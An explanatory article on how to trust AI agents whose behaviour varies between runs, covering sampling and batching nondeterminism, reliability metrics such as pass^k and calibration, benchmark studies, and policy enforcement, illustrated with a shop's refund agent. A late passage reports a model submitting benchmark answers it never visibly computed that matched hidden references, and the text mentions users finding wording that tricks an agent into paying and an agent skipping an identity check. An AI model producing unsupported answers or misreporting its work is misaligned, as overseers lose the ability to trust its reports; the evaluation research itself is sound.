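# Trust Frameworks for AI Agents That Behave Variably

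## What is a trust framework for AI agents, and why do agents behave variably?

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool to carry it out, observes the result and repeats until the task ends or something stops it. Firms use agents to fix code, search documents and deal with customers. An agent given the same task twice may take different steps and reach a different result, which makes it harder to decide how far to rely on the agent. Ordinary software that passes a test today will usually pass it tomorrow if nobody changes the program, but an agent that succeeds once may fail on its next attempt.

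A trust framework is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine what an agent may do, what evidence is required, and what happens when that evidence fails. Permission rules specify which actions the agent may take and under which conditions. Bounds limit the agent's authority, meaning the effects that the surrounding system currently lets it cause. The agent is free to choose within those bounds, an arrangement known as bounded autonomy. Monitors track the agent's runs (a run is one complete attempt at one task) and report signs of failure or change. A fallback is what the system does instead when the agent is not allowed to continue or cannot.

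Most of this machinery sits outside the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "harness" to mean the software layer that wraps the model's loop, coordinates its tools and context, and manages how safety rules are enforced. A check in the harness that rejects any refund above £100 works the same way on every run, whereas an instruction to the model such as "never refund more than £100" only shifts the odds of what it writes next.

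Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day. The agent is allowed to look up orders, refund up to £100 on its own, and pass cases to staff. The £100 cap limits its authority, a daily count of refunds would be a simple monitor, and the staff queue is the fallback.

### The agent loop

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, write the loop as a chain, with *r* counting the rounds:

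state *S*ᵣ → model output *Y*ᵣ → action *A*ᵣ → observation *O*ᵣ → new state *S*ᵣ₊₁

For the refund agent, the state holds the customer's goal, the conversation so far, the refund policy, the account history, the list of tools, and the current condition of the order database and support queue. The harness turns part of this state into text, called the context, and feeds it to the model. A parser converts the model's output into an action, such as a call to the lookup tool for order A173. The database returns a record, the harness adds it to the state, and the next round begins. The run's trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations.

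Within each round, the model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token is added to the context before the model scores the next. One different token can therefore change the rest of the output. In a chatbot, this might change only the wording, but if it causes an agent's parser to extract a different action, the agent observes something different and later rounds start from a different state.

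### How one token changes a refund

Hydari and Iqbal work this through with invented scores for a support agent. The context ends with the words "refund order please", and four tokens compete to come next, each standing for one action. (A real model would split the names of the actions into several tokens, and the runs would part at the first piece that differs.) The model gives each candidate *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

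*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top candidate, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the candidates.

| Next action | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Pass the case to a person | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
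| Ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The decoder, the software that selects the token, lays these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a pseudo-random number. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.637. With a draw of 0.60, it might find that the parcel never left the depot and refund £40. With a draw of 0.65, it passes the same message to a member of staff, and the customer waits until morning. Either response is defensible, but denying the request without looking at the order, which happens with a draw of 0.99, is not.

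If all 1,000 daily requests had these scores, the agent would refuse about 19 at the first step at temperature 1, about one at temperature 0.5, and about 79 at temperature 2. Two runs of the same request at temperature 1 would start with the same action 47% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities), though much of the disagreement would be harmless. These scores are invented, so measuring a real agent's consistency would require running it repeatedly.

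### Where variation enters

Sampling is only one source. Hydari and Iqbal sort the causes into layers and ask, for each, what an engineer can hold fixed or play back. Applied to the refund agent, their scheme looks like this:

| Layer | How two runs of one request come to differ | What an engineer can replay |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The decoder draws a different token | The whole output, given the same model, context, decoder settings and random-number state, if the scores stay put |
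| Model serving | The same context gets slightly different scores, because the batch, the numerical precision or the model version changed | Little on a hosted service, where a seed does not help; a firm with its own servers can fix versions, shapes and numerical routines |
| Context | The software retrieves another passage of the refund policy, or the memory or tool list has changed | The model call, if someone saved the exact context |
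| Parsing and orchestration | A timeout, a retry or a validation rule sends the run down another path | Part of it, with the parser version, rules, application state and timing fixed |
| Tools and environment | The order database returns a different record | The tool results, from recordings, snapshots or stand-ins |

They add a last layer for the business outcome, where the differences accumulate and which no seed controls directly.

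Sampling is random only in a loose sense. The decoder uses numbers that an algorithm generates from a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. Two copies of a model with matching seeds, contexts and arithmetic will produce the same text, even while sampling.

The table is most useful after a mistake. To replay a wrongful refund, the shop needs the context, the raw output, the parsed action, the tool's result and any retries, all from the original run. If it logged only the final answer, it can only rerun the request against today's database, which doesn't reproduce the original conditions. Even a full log holds results only for the calls that the original run made, so a replay that takes a different path will soon need a result that isn't in the log.

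### Why temperature zero does not remove variation

At temperature zero, the decoder always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random, a method called greedy decoding. (Software treats this setting as a special case because the formula would divide by zero.) Greedy decoding removes only the variation that comes from sampling. The database can still change, a tool can still time out, and the provider can still replace the model. Less obviously, the token scores themselves vary between runs.

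Computers store such scores to a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer might add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 in a format that keeps three significant digits. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same happens with each remaining 4, so the total is 1,000. In pairs, 1,000 + 4 still rounds to 1,000, but 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1,000 + 8 makes 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real formats can be this imprecise. BF16, which is commonly used to run models, stores between two and three significant digits.

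The order changes because a server runs each request in a batch with other customers' requests, which is much cheaper than running them singly. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a four-number sum. When a row *a, b, c, d* is alone on the graphics processor, the software splits it between two computing units to keep both busy, and they produce (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When four rows arrive together, each unit takes whole rows and adds *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* in sequence. With the numbers above, a request would get 1,010 if it ran alone and 1,000 if it ran with the others.

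*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, identifies changes in batch size as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature zero. Batch size depends on the server's load, which customers can neither see nor control. The lab asked one large open model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

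Batching may not explain all of the variation. The lab holds that the calculation gives identical results when the batch is identical. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, found an exception on one type of processor, where a request alone in its batch produced three different texts in three runs until they disabled one vendor's attention routine.

The rounding usually has no noticeable effect. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying sets of other prompts and tracked the token probabilities. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely moved, while those between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, and by similar amounts across models and processors. Under greedy decoding, a shift changes the chosen token only when it reverses the order of the top two candidates. If an agent gives a lookup a probability of 63.7%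 and a handover 20.2%, the gap is wide enough that the lookup is safe. A refund agent at temperature zero will therefore vary mainly on requests where two actions are almost equally probable, and the right action in those cases tends to be open to dispute.

Batching seems to have only a small effect on tool calls. Qi and colleagues took 188 function-calling queries from a public benchmark and changed only the shape of the batch. The tool call changed in two cases, or about 1%, although with so few changes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 4%. Long outputs changed more often. In the same group's main experiments, which used 500-token outputs, pairs of greedy runs that differed only in the other requests in the batch produced identical text 52.59% of the time.

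Rounding errors have more chances to spread when an agent reasons at length before it acts. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a small reasoning model on competition mathematics with greedy decoding, under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. The model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across these combinations. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation fell to zero on that test.

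### What repeatable output costs

The established solution is batch-invariant computation, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It gives up some of the parallel work that makes batching fast. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a server that produced 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and output fell by 56% to about 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74%.

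Later methods make output deterministic with less slowdown. Gond and colleagues let the server run at full speed, recheck short stretches of text using a calculation of fixed shape, and roll back where the results differ. More than half of requests need no rollback. Qi and colleagues fix the shape of the calculation and keep the standard routines. On the serving program vLLM, this added 5.4–6.9% to response time, while the batch-invariant mode more than doubled it. Their timings come from models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, but the objection that determinism is too slow is weakening.

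The guarantees are narrower than the name suggests. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the batch-invariant mode of vLLM and the deterministic mode of SGLang, a comparable program. They varied the batch, how the server split the prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. On one small model, every configuration gave mismatched scores in every kind of test. Their own system, which they back with machine-checked proofs, matched throughout. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, software routines and number format from their guarantee, so a server upgrade can alter the answers of a previously repeatable system. A shop that rents its model through a provider cannot install any of these systems itself.

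### Would determinism solve the problem?

Suppose the shop could make its agent perfectly repeatable. One way to use this is to keep sampling but fix a seed for each request. The probabilities wouldn't change, so over 1,000 different requests with the scores above, the agent would still refuse about 19. It would refuse those same customers again if they sent the same message with the same seed, and it would be wrong about as often as before.

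Greedy decoding can raise or lower the error rate. It would remove those 19 refusals, since a lookup has the highest score. But suppose that 50 requests a day concern orders that arrived incomplete, and that the model misreads the policy on them, giving a wrongful refusal a probability of 60% and a correct refund 40%. Sampling would wrongly refuse about 30 of these customers, while greedy decoding would refuse all 50. If the probabilities were swapped, greedy decoding would refuse none. For each kind of request, it makes the error rate either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the model's most probable answer is right. Qin and colleagues state that their definition of determinism does not require correct output.

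Repeatability also applies only to identical contexts, and customers word their messages differently. On a deterministic system, passing a test 100 times with the same wording provides no more evidence than passing it once.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, go further and argue that variation is worth having. They separate three goals: identical bits on every run, a stable distribution of outputs, and stable meaning even when the wording varies. They would pursue the last two. One of their reasons is that sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the majority answer beats a single greedy attempt on mathematics problems. Their argument about testing is the most relevant to trust. A greedy test of the refund agent would never show the refusals that customers get 1.9% of the time once the shop turns sampling on. It takes about 120 sampled runs to have a 90%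 chance of seeing at least one. They add that an attack that works against a deterministic model works every time.

Their evidence counts against greedy decoding and testing each prompt once, but much less against repeatable arithmetic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a user-set seed for each request that makes output repeatable at temperatures above zero, with an average slowdown of 34.35%. A tester can then draw 120 different runs and replay exactly the one that went wrong. This makes determinism useful in a trust framework for debugging, regression tests and investigating incidents, although it does not make the agent's next answer any more likely to be right.

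### Random variation, drift and systematic failure

An agent can depart from what its operator wants in ways that look alike in a single incident and call for different responses.

Random variation is the difference between runs when nothing lasting has changed. For example, the refund agent might wrongly pay 10 requests in 1,000. The errors would be on different requests each day, and running the same request again would probably give the right result. The shop can estimate this error rate and budget for it. At £100 a refund, the loss is at most £1,000 a day. Checking individual actions helps, and a second attempt may too. Rewriting the agent's instructions after each unlucky run doesn't help, because the next day's errors will be on other requests.

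Drift is a lasting change in the distribution of behaviour, such as when the shop's 10 wrong payments rise to 25 and stay there. Joshi and colleagues point out that providers may replace a model behind an unchanged name, and that new drivers and software libraries also alter the model's arithmetic. Customers' habits change too. After drift, the shop's earlier test results no longer describe the agent it runs, so it is sensible to cut the agent's authority until new tests are in. Deciding whether a rise to 25 wrong payments is drift or chance is a separate statistical problem.

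A systematic failure is an error that the same conditions repeatedly cause, like the misread policy on incomplete orders. More runs do not average it out, because ten attempts at such a request may agree on the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confidence. Someone has to find and correct the cause or add a hard condition, which is a requirement that must be met before the system allows the action, regardless of other evidence. A good log makes the diagnosis easier. Suppose the shop reruns the failed request 100 times from the saved context, with fresh seeds. If it fails twice, bad luck is the likely explanation, but if it fails 98 times, the fault is systematic. If the previous version of the model is still available and fails only twice on the same context, the update introduced the fault.

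Users can deliberately cause some systematic failures. Suppose a customer finds wording that makes the agent pay, and shares it. The shop's record of 10 errors in 1,000 no longer predicts how often the agent will fail, because that now depends on how many people use the trick. If every request in a day used it, the agent could pay out £100,000 without any single payment exceeding its £100 limit.

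## How variable are current agents, and how is that measured?

Testers measure an agent's variability by running it several times on the same task and comparing the results. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) report a success rate from one run of each task, which doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task again. Researchers have begun to repeat the runs, and the results make agents look considerably less dependable.

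### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) credits pass@k to a 2021 evaluation of models that write code, and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. Pass@k suits coding because a programmer can ask for ten versions of a function, test them all and keep one that passes. Pass^k suits customer service because a refund agent has already sent the money after its first run, so the shop needs every run to be right.

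An agent may complete many more tasks at least once than it completes every time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a GPT-5-based agent that operates a desktop computer ten times on each task in the OSWorld benchmark. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%, so it could do roughly 42% of the tasks but did not do them every time.

If a tester runs one task *n* times and sees *c* successes, the usual estimates are:

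pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*, so the pass^k estimate is the share of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. For a whole benchmark, the tester averages the estimate over the tasks.

### How little ten runs establish

Suppose the refund agent handles one request correctly in 8 runs out of 10, and the shop wants to know pass^8. There are 45 ways to pick eight runs from ten, and only one of them leaves out both failures, so the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power would instead give 16.8%.

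The calculator method treats 0.8 as the agent's true success rate, when it is only the rate in one small batch. Batches come out high or low by luck, and raising the rate to the eighth power overstates the result for lucky batches far more than it understates it for unlucky ones. If the true rate were 0.8 and the shop ran many batches of ten, the calculator method would give 28.7% on average, although the right answer is 16.8%. The formula with combinations would average exactly 16.8%, but its results for individual batches vary widely, from 100% after ten successes to 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after seven or fewer. It is therefore useful for averaging over hundreds of tasks but unreliable for judging a single task.

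Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, whichever formula is used. With 8 successes in 10, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 49% to 94%. For pass^8, the chance that eight runs all succeed, the interval runs from 0.3% to 63%, which is far too wide to determine how much authority the agent should have.

Pass^*k* also falls as *k* rises. An agent that is right 99% of the time has a pass^8 of 92% and a pass^100 of 37%. If about eight customers a week report an incomplete parcel, pass^8 for those requests is the chance that the shop handles all eight correctly.

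### Two agents with the same average

Suppose the shop is choosing between two agents that each succeed 80% of the time overall. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every kind of request. Agent B always succeeds on 80% of the kinds and always fails on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 16.8% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

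The last row uses a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the observed success rate on a task, averaged over tasks. A task scores 1 when all its runs agree and 0 when they split evenly. Agent A scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36.

Agent B is easier to contain. Once the shop knows which kinds of request the agent gets wrong, it can send those to staff and let the agent handle the rest. The shop can't do this with Agent A, which might fail on any request. A second attempt or a second opinion would help Agent A, though, but not Agent B, because Agent B's errors are systematic.

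Outcome consistency means little on its own, since an agent that fails every task also scores 1. Using few runs also inflates the score, because their outcomes often agree by chance. With five runs per task, Agent A would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

Real agents mix the two patterns. Toloka, an AI data company, studied tasks that a GPT or Claude model sometimes passed and sometimes failed (*Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*). In about 74% of cases, every failing run got the same field wrong in the same way. Newer models tended to fix these intermittent failures, but they still failed 93% to 99% of the tasks that the old model always failed. If that holds elsewhere, an upgrade moves an agent from Agent A's pattern towards Agent B's.

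### Measuring paths, costs and confidence

Success rates leave out much that a shop would want to know. Rabanser and colleagues drew four dimensions from how safety-critical industries such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking assess their systems. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions, and robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how bad the consequences are. They split these dimensions into 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

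| Measure | Calculation | What a low score would mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Mean of (2*p* − 1)² | The same request succeeds on some runs and fails on others |
| Trajectory consistency, mix of actions | 1 − mean Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between distributions) between the action frequencies of two runs | One run looks up the order five times, another asks the customer |
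| Trajectory consistency, order of actions | 1 − mean edit distance between two runs, divided by the length of the longer | The same steps come in a different order |
| Resource consistency | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and calls | One run costs 2p and the next costs £1 |
| Robustness to tool faults, changed data formats and paraphrase (three measures) | Success rate under the change ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 | A timeout, a new date format or "money back pls" throws the agent off |
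| Calibration | 1 − mean gap between stated confidence and success rate, within bands of similar confidence | The agent is 90% confident and right half the time |
| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | Confidence is no guide to which refunds are wrong |
| Brier score | 1 − mean of (confidence − outcome)², with outcome 1 or 0 | Confidence is far from the results overall |
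| Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule broken | The agent often skips the identity check |
| Harm severity | 1 − mean severity where it broke a rule (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) | When the agent breaks a rule, the damage is large |

The two trajectory measures can easily differ for the same pair of runs. Suppose one run of the refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy, checks the customer's identity and pays, and another run reads the policy first but is otherwise the same. Both runs use the same four actions equally often, so the score for the mix of actions is 1. Turning one four-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the score for the order is 0.5.

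An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, or the reverse, which matters to anyone using an agent's confidence to decide which cases staff should see. An agent that succeeds on 80% of requests and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which requests it got wrong. Another agent, also right 80% of the time, reports 99% confidence on every success and 95% on every failure. It is badly overconfident, with a calibration score of 0.82, but the shop could pay automatically when confidence is above 97%, send the rest to staff, and catch every error.

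The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency averages the outcome, trajectory and resource scores, robustness averages its three measures, and predictability is the Brier score alone. Awkwardly, this gives the agent that always reports 80% confidence a higher predictability score (0.84) than the overconfident agent that flags all its errors (0.82).

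### Small gains in two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer and can change bookings and issue refunds. A run succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. They used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

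Each agent attempted each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it to be set. This leaves other causes of variation, such as batching, in place. Further runs included injected faults in tool calls, altered field names and date formats, and five paraphrases of each task with typos and abbreviations. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.

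Reliability improved only slightly over those two years, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Outcome consistency was low throughout. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and does not always use the same one. Models that reason at length before answering were more reliable overall, though not noticeably more consistent on τ-bench.

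The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and take it as a sign of unstable planning. Costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA, and were less predictable on harder tasks.

Paraphrasing a request hurt some models much more than others. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy, but on GAIA several dropped sharply. An airline agent has a short list of tools, so it usually still picks the right one after a slight misreading. An agent searching the open web may start in a different direction and not recover. The refund agent is closer to the airline case. Customers also differ in personality. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, gave simulated customers different personalities and found that a support agent's pass rate on one task was 50% with some and 100%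 with others. They ran only 19 such conversations, so this is weak evidence at most.

Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to tool faults, but the test was easy. The fault injector made 20% of calls fail, but in the published pseudocode it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would have returned a fault to the agent. The result is therefore little evidence of how an agent would handle a longer outage, such as a shop's order database going down for an hour.

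Calibration improved clearly in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, however, stayed flat on GAIA and got worse there in some of the newest models. It improved on τ-bench, but from such a low base that for most models, keeping only the high-confidence runs was no better than keeping runs at random. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than random. On present evidence, a refund agent's own confidence is a weak basis for deciding which cases a person should review.

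One model's scores show how the average can mislead. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives these figures for the two benchmarks:

| | One benchmark | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 1.00 | 0.96 |

GPT-5.5's predictability score of 0.84 is no evidence that it can tell its good runs from its bad ones, because an agent with 79.5% accuracy that reported 79.5% confidence on every task would get the same score. The high robustness score, which comes partly from the gentle fault test, raises the overall figure further. A buyer would do better to look at the separate measures, as Rabanser and colleagues also advise.

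They keep safety out of the average because a catastrophe in 1% of cases would hardly lower it. Their safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times the mean severity of violations. This is still a kind of average, so at the shop's 1,000 requests a day, a score of 0.96 could mean 160 minor violations or 40 severe ones. On τ-bench, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, but the most common violation for all 15 models was a wrong charge or refund.

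Rabanser and colleagues list several limits to their results. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and one harness for each. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. The choice of measures is partly subjective. Running the agents at temperature zero may have made them look more consistent than they would be at the settings where they are most accurate. The researchers also did not test deliberate attacks.

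Errors in the benchmark also distort the measures. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident will look overconfident. Dropping the 24 faulty airline tasks improved calibration but did not reliably improve consistency, which suggests that the low consistency scores reflect the agents more than the answer keys.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would solve the problem of inconsistency, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. But they say no current agent is near perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Until one is, two agents with equal accuracy can differ as much as Agent A and Agent B.

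### Results on newer models

Later models still vary. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) used public leaderboard runs from Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. They had five runs per task and treated the earliest run's result as the recorded score.

| Model | Tasks passed on the recorded run | Of these, failed at least one other run |
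|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 13 (28%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 21 (49%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 11 (30%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 11 (58%) |

Across the five models, 68 of 180 recorded passes (38%) were not reproduced when the tasks were repeated, and every model lost more than a quarter of its passes. The leaderboard entries used different harnesses, so the table does not reliably show which model is most consistent.

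The same group tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that scores each run as a pass, a partial success or a failure. Over five runs of each of 87 tasks, it passed 24 tasks at least once (a pass@5 of 27.6%) and only 12 every time (a pass^5 of 13.8%). Of all individual runs, 19.3% passed. About 22% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same task. Most of this came from a few unstable tasks, and scores on the typical task barely changed between runs. A shop might also find that a few kinds of request cause most of its agent's inconsistency, and could look for them.

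Measured variability can differ between rounds of the same test. In those 87 tasks, Sonnet 4.6's result changed between pass, partial and fail on 25.3%. Sediqin and colleagues then repeated 50 of the tasks under the same configuration, and the result changed on 23 of them (46%), when they had expected about 13. Chance would not usually produce so large a difference, so something in the hosted model or its surroundings may have changed between the two rounds, but they do not identify a cause.

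Seven other models each changed result on between 18% and 40% of those 50 tasks. Newer versions were not always more stable. Claude Opus 5.5 changed result on 38% of the tasks and its predecessor, Opus 5, on 22%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap because there were so few tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5.5 was the more stable of the two.

Measuring stability also reveals little about how an agent got its result. GPT-5.6 Sol was the steadiest model on Agents' Last Exam, at 18%. Yet Sediqin and colleagues found that in 49 of the 97 tasks they could check, it gave answers it had never visibly computed. These were mostly values that matched the hidden reference but appeared in none of its sources or program output. They count a pass as trusted only if the benchmark's grader reproduces it, the answer has a traceable origin, the agent made no seriously false claim about its work, and the result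 is stable over five runs. On Agents' Last Exam, 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 did, and instability was the main reason for rejection.

### Randomness, ambiguity and planning

The shop needs to know why an agent varies to decide what to fix. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to separate three causes by changing one thing at a time and running each task three times.

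To control randomness, they set the temperature to zero and used arithmetic that gives the same result at any batch size. They could do this only with three smaller open models. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. For all three models, pass^3 stayed well below the single-run success rate, so some tasks still succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

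They tested the other causes on stronger models. The figures are pass^3, the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, no explanation of the failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
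| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan drawn from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan refined once more | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Ambiguity made a large difference. A customer who writes "please sort out my broken kettle" may want a refund or a replacement, and an agent that has to guess may guess differently each time. Clearer instructions helped all three models, and having a simulated user explain what had gone wrong before a retry helped more. These gains are probably larger than a shop could expect, because the researchers wrote the clarifications using the benchmark's grading script, and the simulated user had access to the grading results. Real customers have no such script, although an agent can ask them what they want.

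Giving agents a plan based on earlier runs has had mixed results. After several runs of a task, the researchers had a model write a plan from what had worked and failed, then gave the agent that plan on later runs. GPT-5 improved with each round, Kimi improved and then slipped a little, and Claude did worse than with no plan. The researchers suspect this was because Claude tended to solve tasks through code, which hid some of its actions from the model that wrote the plans. They also told that model which runs had actually succeeded, which an operator often wouldn't know.

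The researchers compared two conditions by counting individual tasks, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. If *b* tasks become reliably solved after a change and *c* tasks stop being reliably solved, McNemar's test computes (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). Suppose the shop rewrites its refund policy, and 30 test requests become reliable while 10 stop being reliable. The result is 400/40, or 10, well above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The shop would have good reason to keep the new policy and could investigate the 10 requests that stopped being reliable.

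### Does it matter if the path varies?

Much of this variation may be harmless. A customer who gets the right refund does not care whether the agent read the policy before or after looking up the order. Variation can even help, since an agent that can take several routes may find a way around a broken tool. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that removing randomness makes agents less able to adapt, although two of their three models did better without randomness. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be useless, and they let users drop trajectory consistency from the average when it does not suit the task.

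An agent can reach the right result through a flawed process. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller offered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so no harm followed, but someone who had guessed the reference could have used the same shortcut. When an agent takes different steps each time, its work is also harder to audit and undo, and its costs are harder to budget for.

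Trajectory consistency can give harmless and dangerous changes in step order the same score. In the four-step refund, swapping the lookup and the policy check gives an order score of 0.5. Paying before checking the customer's identity also gives 0.5, though only that swap could send money to a thief. The shop would do better to block payment until the identity check passes and let the agent do the other steps in any order.

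The shop can also use pass^k for open-ended work, because it counts successes regardless of whether they look alike. If the shop asks its agent for ten apology letters, it may well want them to differ, but it still wants all ten to be fit to send.

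## How does a framework decide which actions to allow?

Before letting an agent vary, an operator must decide which parts of its behaviour have to stay fixed. The refund agent may choose its wording and the order of its lookups, but it may not choose who receives the money, raise the £100 limit or skip the identity check. A mistake on any of the last three could cost the shop money, and ordinary software can check them without interpreting the conversation.

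Commercial tools for writing such rules already exist. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, that checks each tool call against policies kept outside the agent's code. In one example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, only a user named John may use a refund tool, and only for refunds of "$500 or less". The code mistakenly tests for an amount under 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

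Other requirements depend on what happened earlier in the run, such as an identity check before a payment. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reliability as a property of the whole run. An agent is capable if at least one run can reach the goal, but a run is reliable only if every action in it was permissible. The paper's software checks each proposed action against identity, role, data, budget, approval and audit rules together. In the evaluation, the software intervened on 94.8% of the events that broke a rule, and the agents completed 86.9% of their tasks.

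### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract states what a component will do if its inputs meet certain conditions. For the shop's payment tool, the assumption might be that the customer has passed the identity check and the order record is current. The guarantee might be that the tool pays no more than £100, and only to the card used for the order.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes a system that turns contracts about tool calls into small state machines. For the refund agent, the machine would start in the state "identity not checked" and block any payment call until the identity tool returned a match. It always produces the same result for the same sequence of calls and results, and it checks each call far faster than a language model could.

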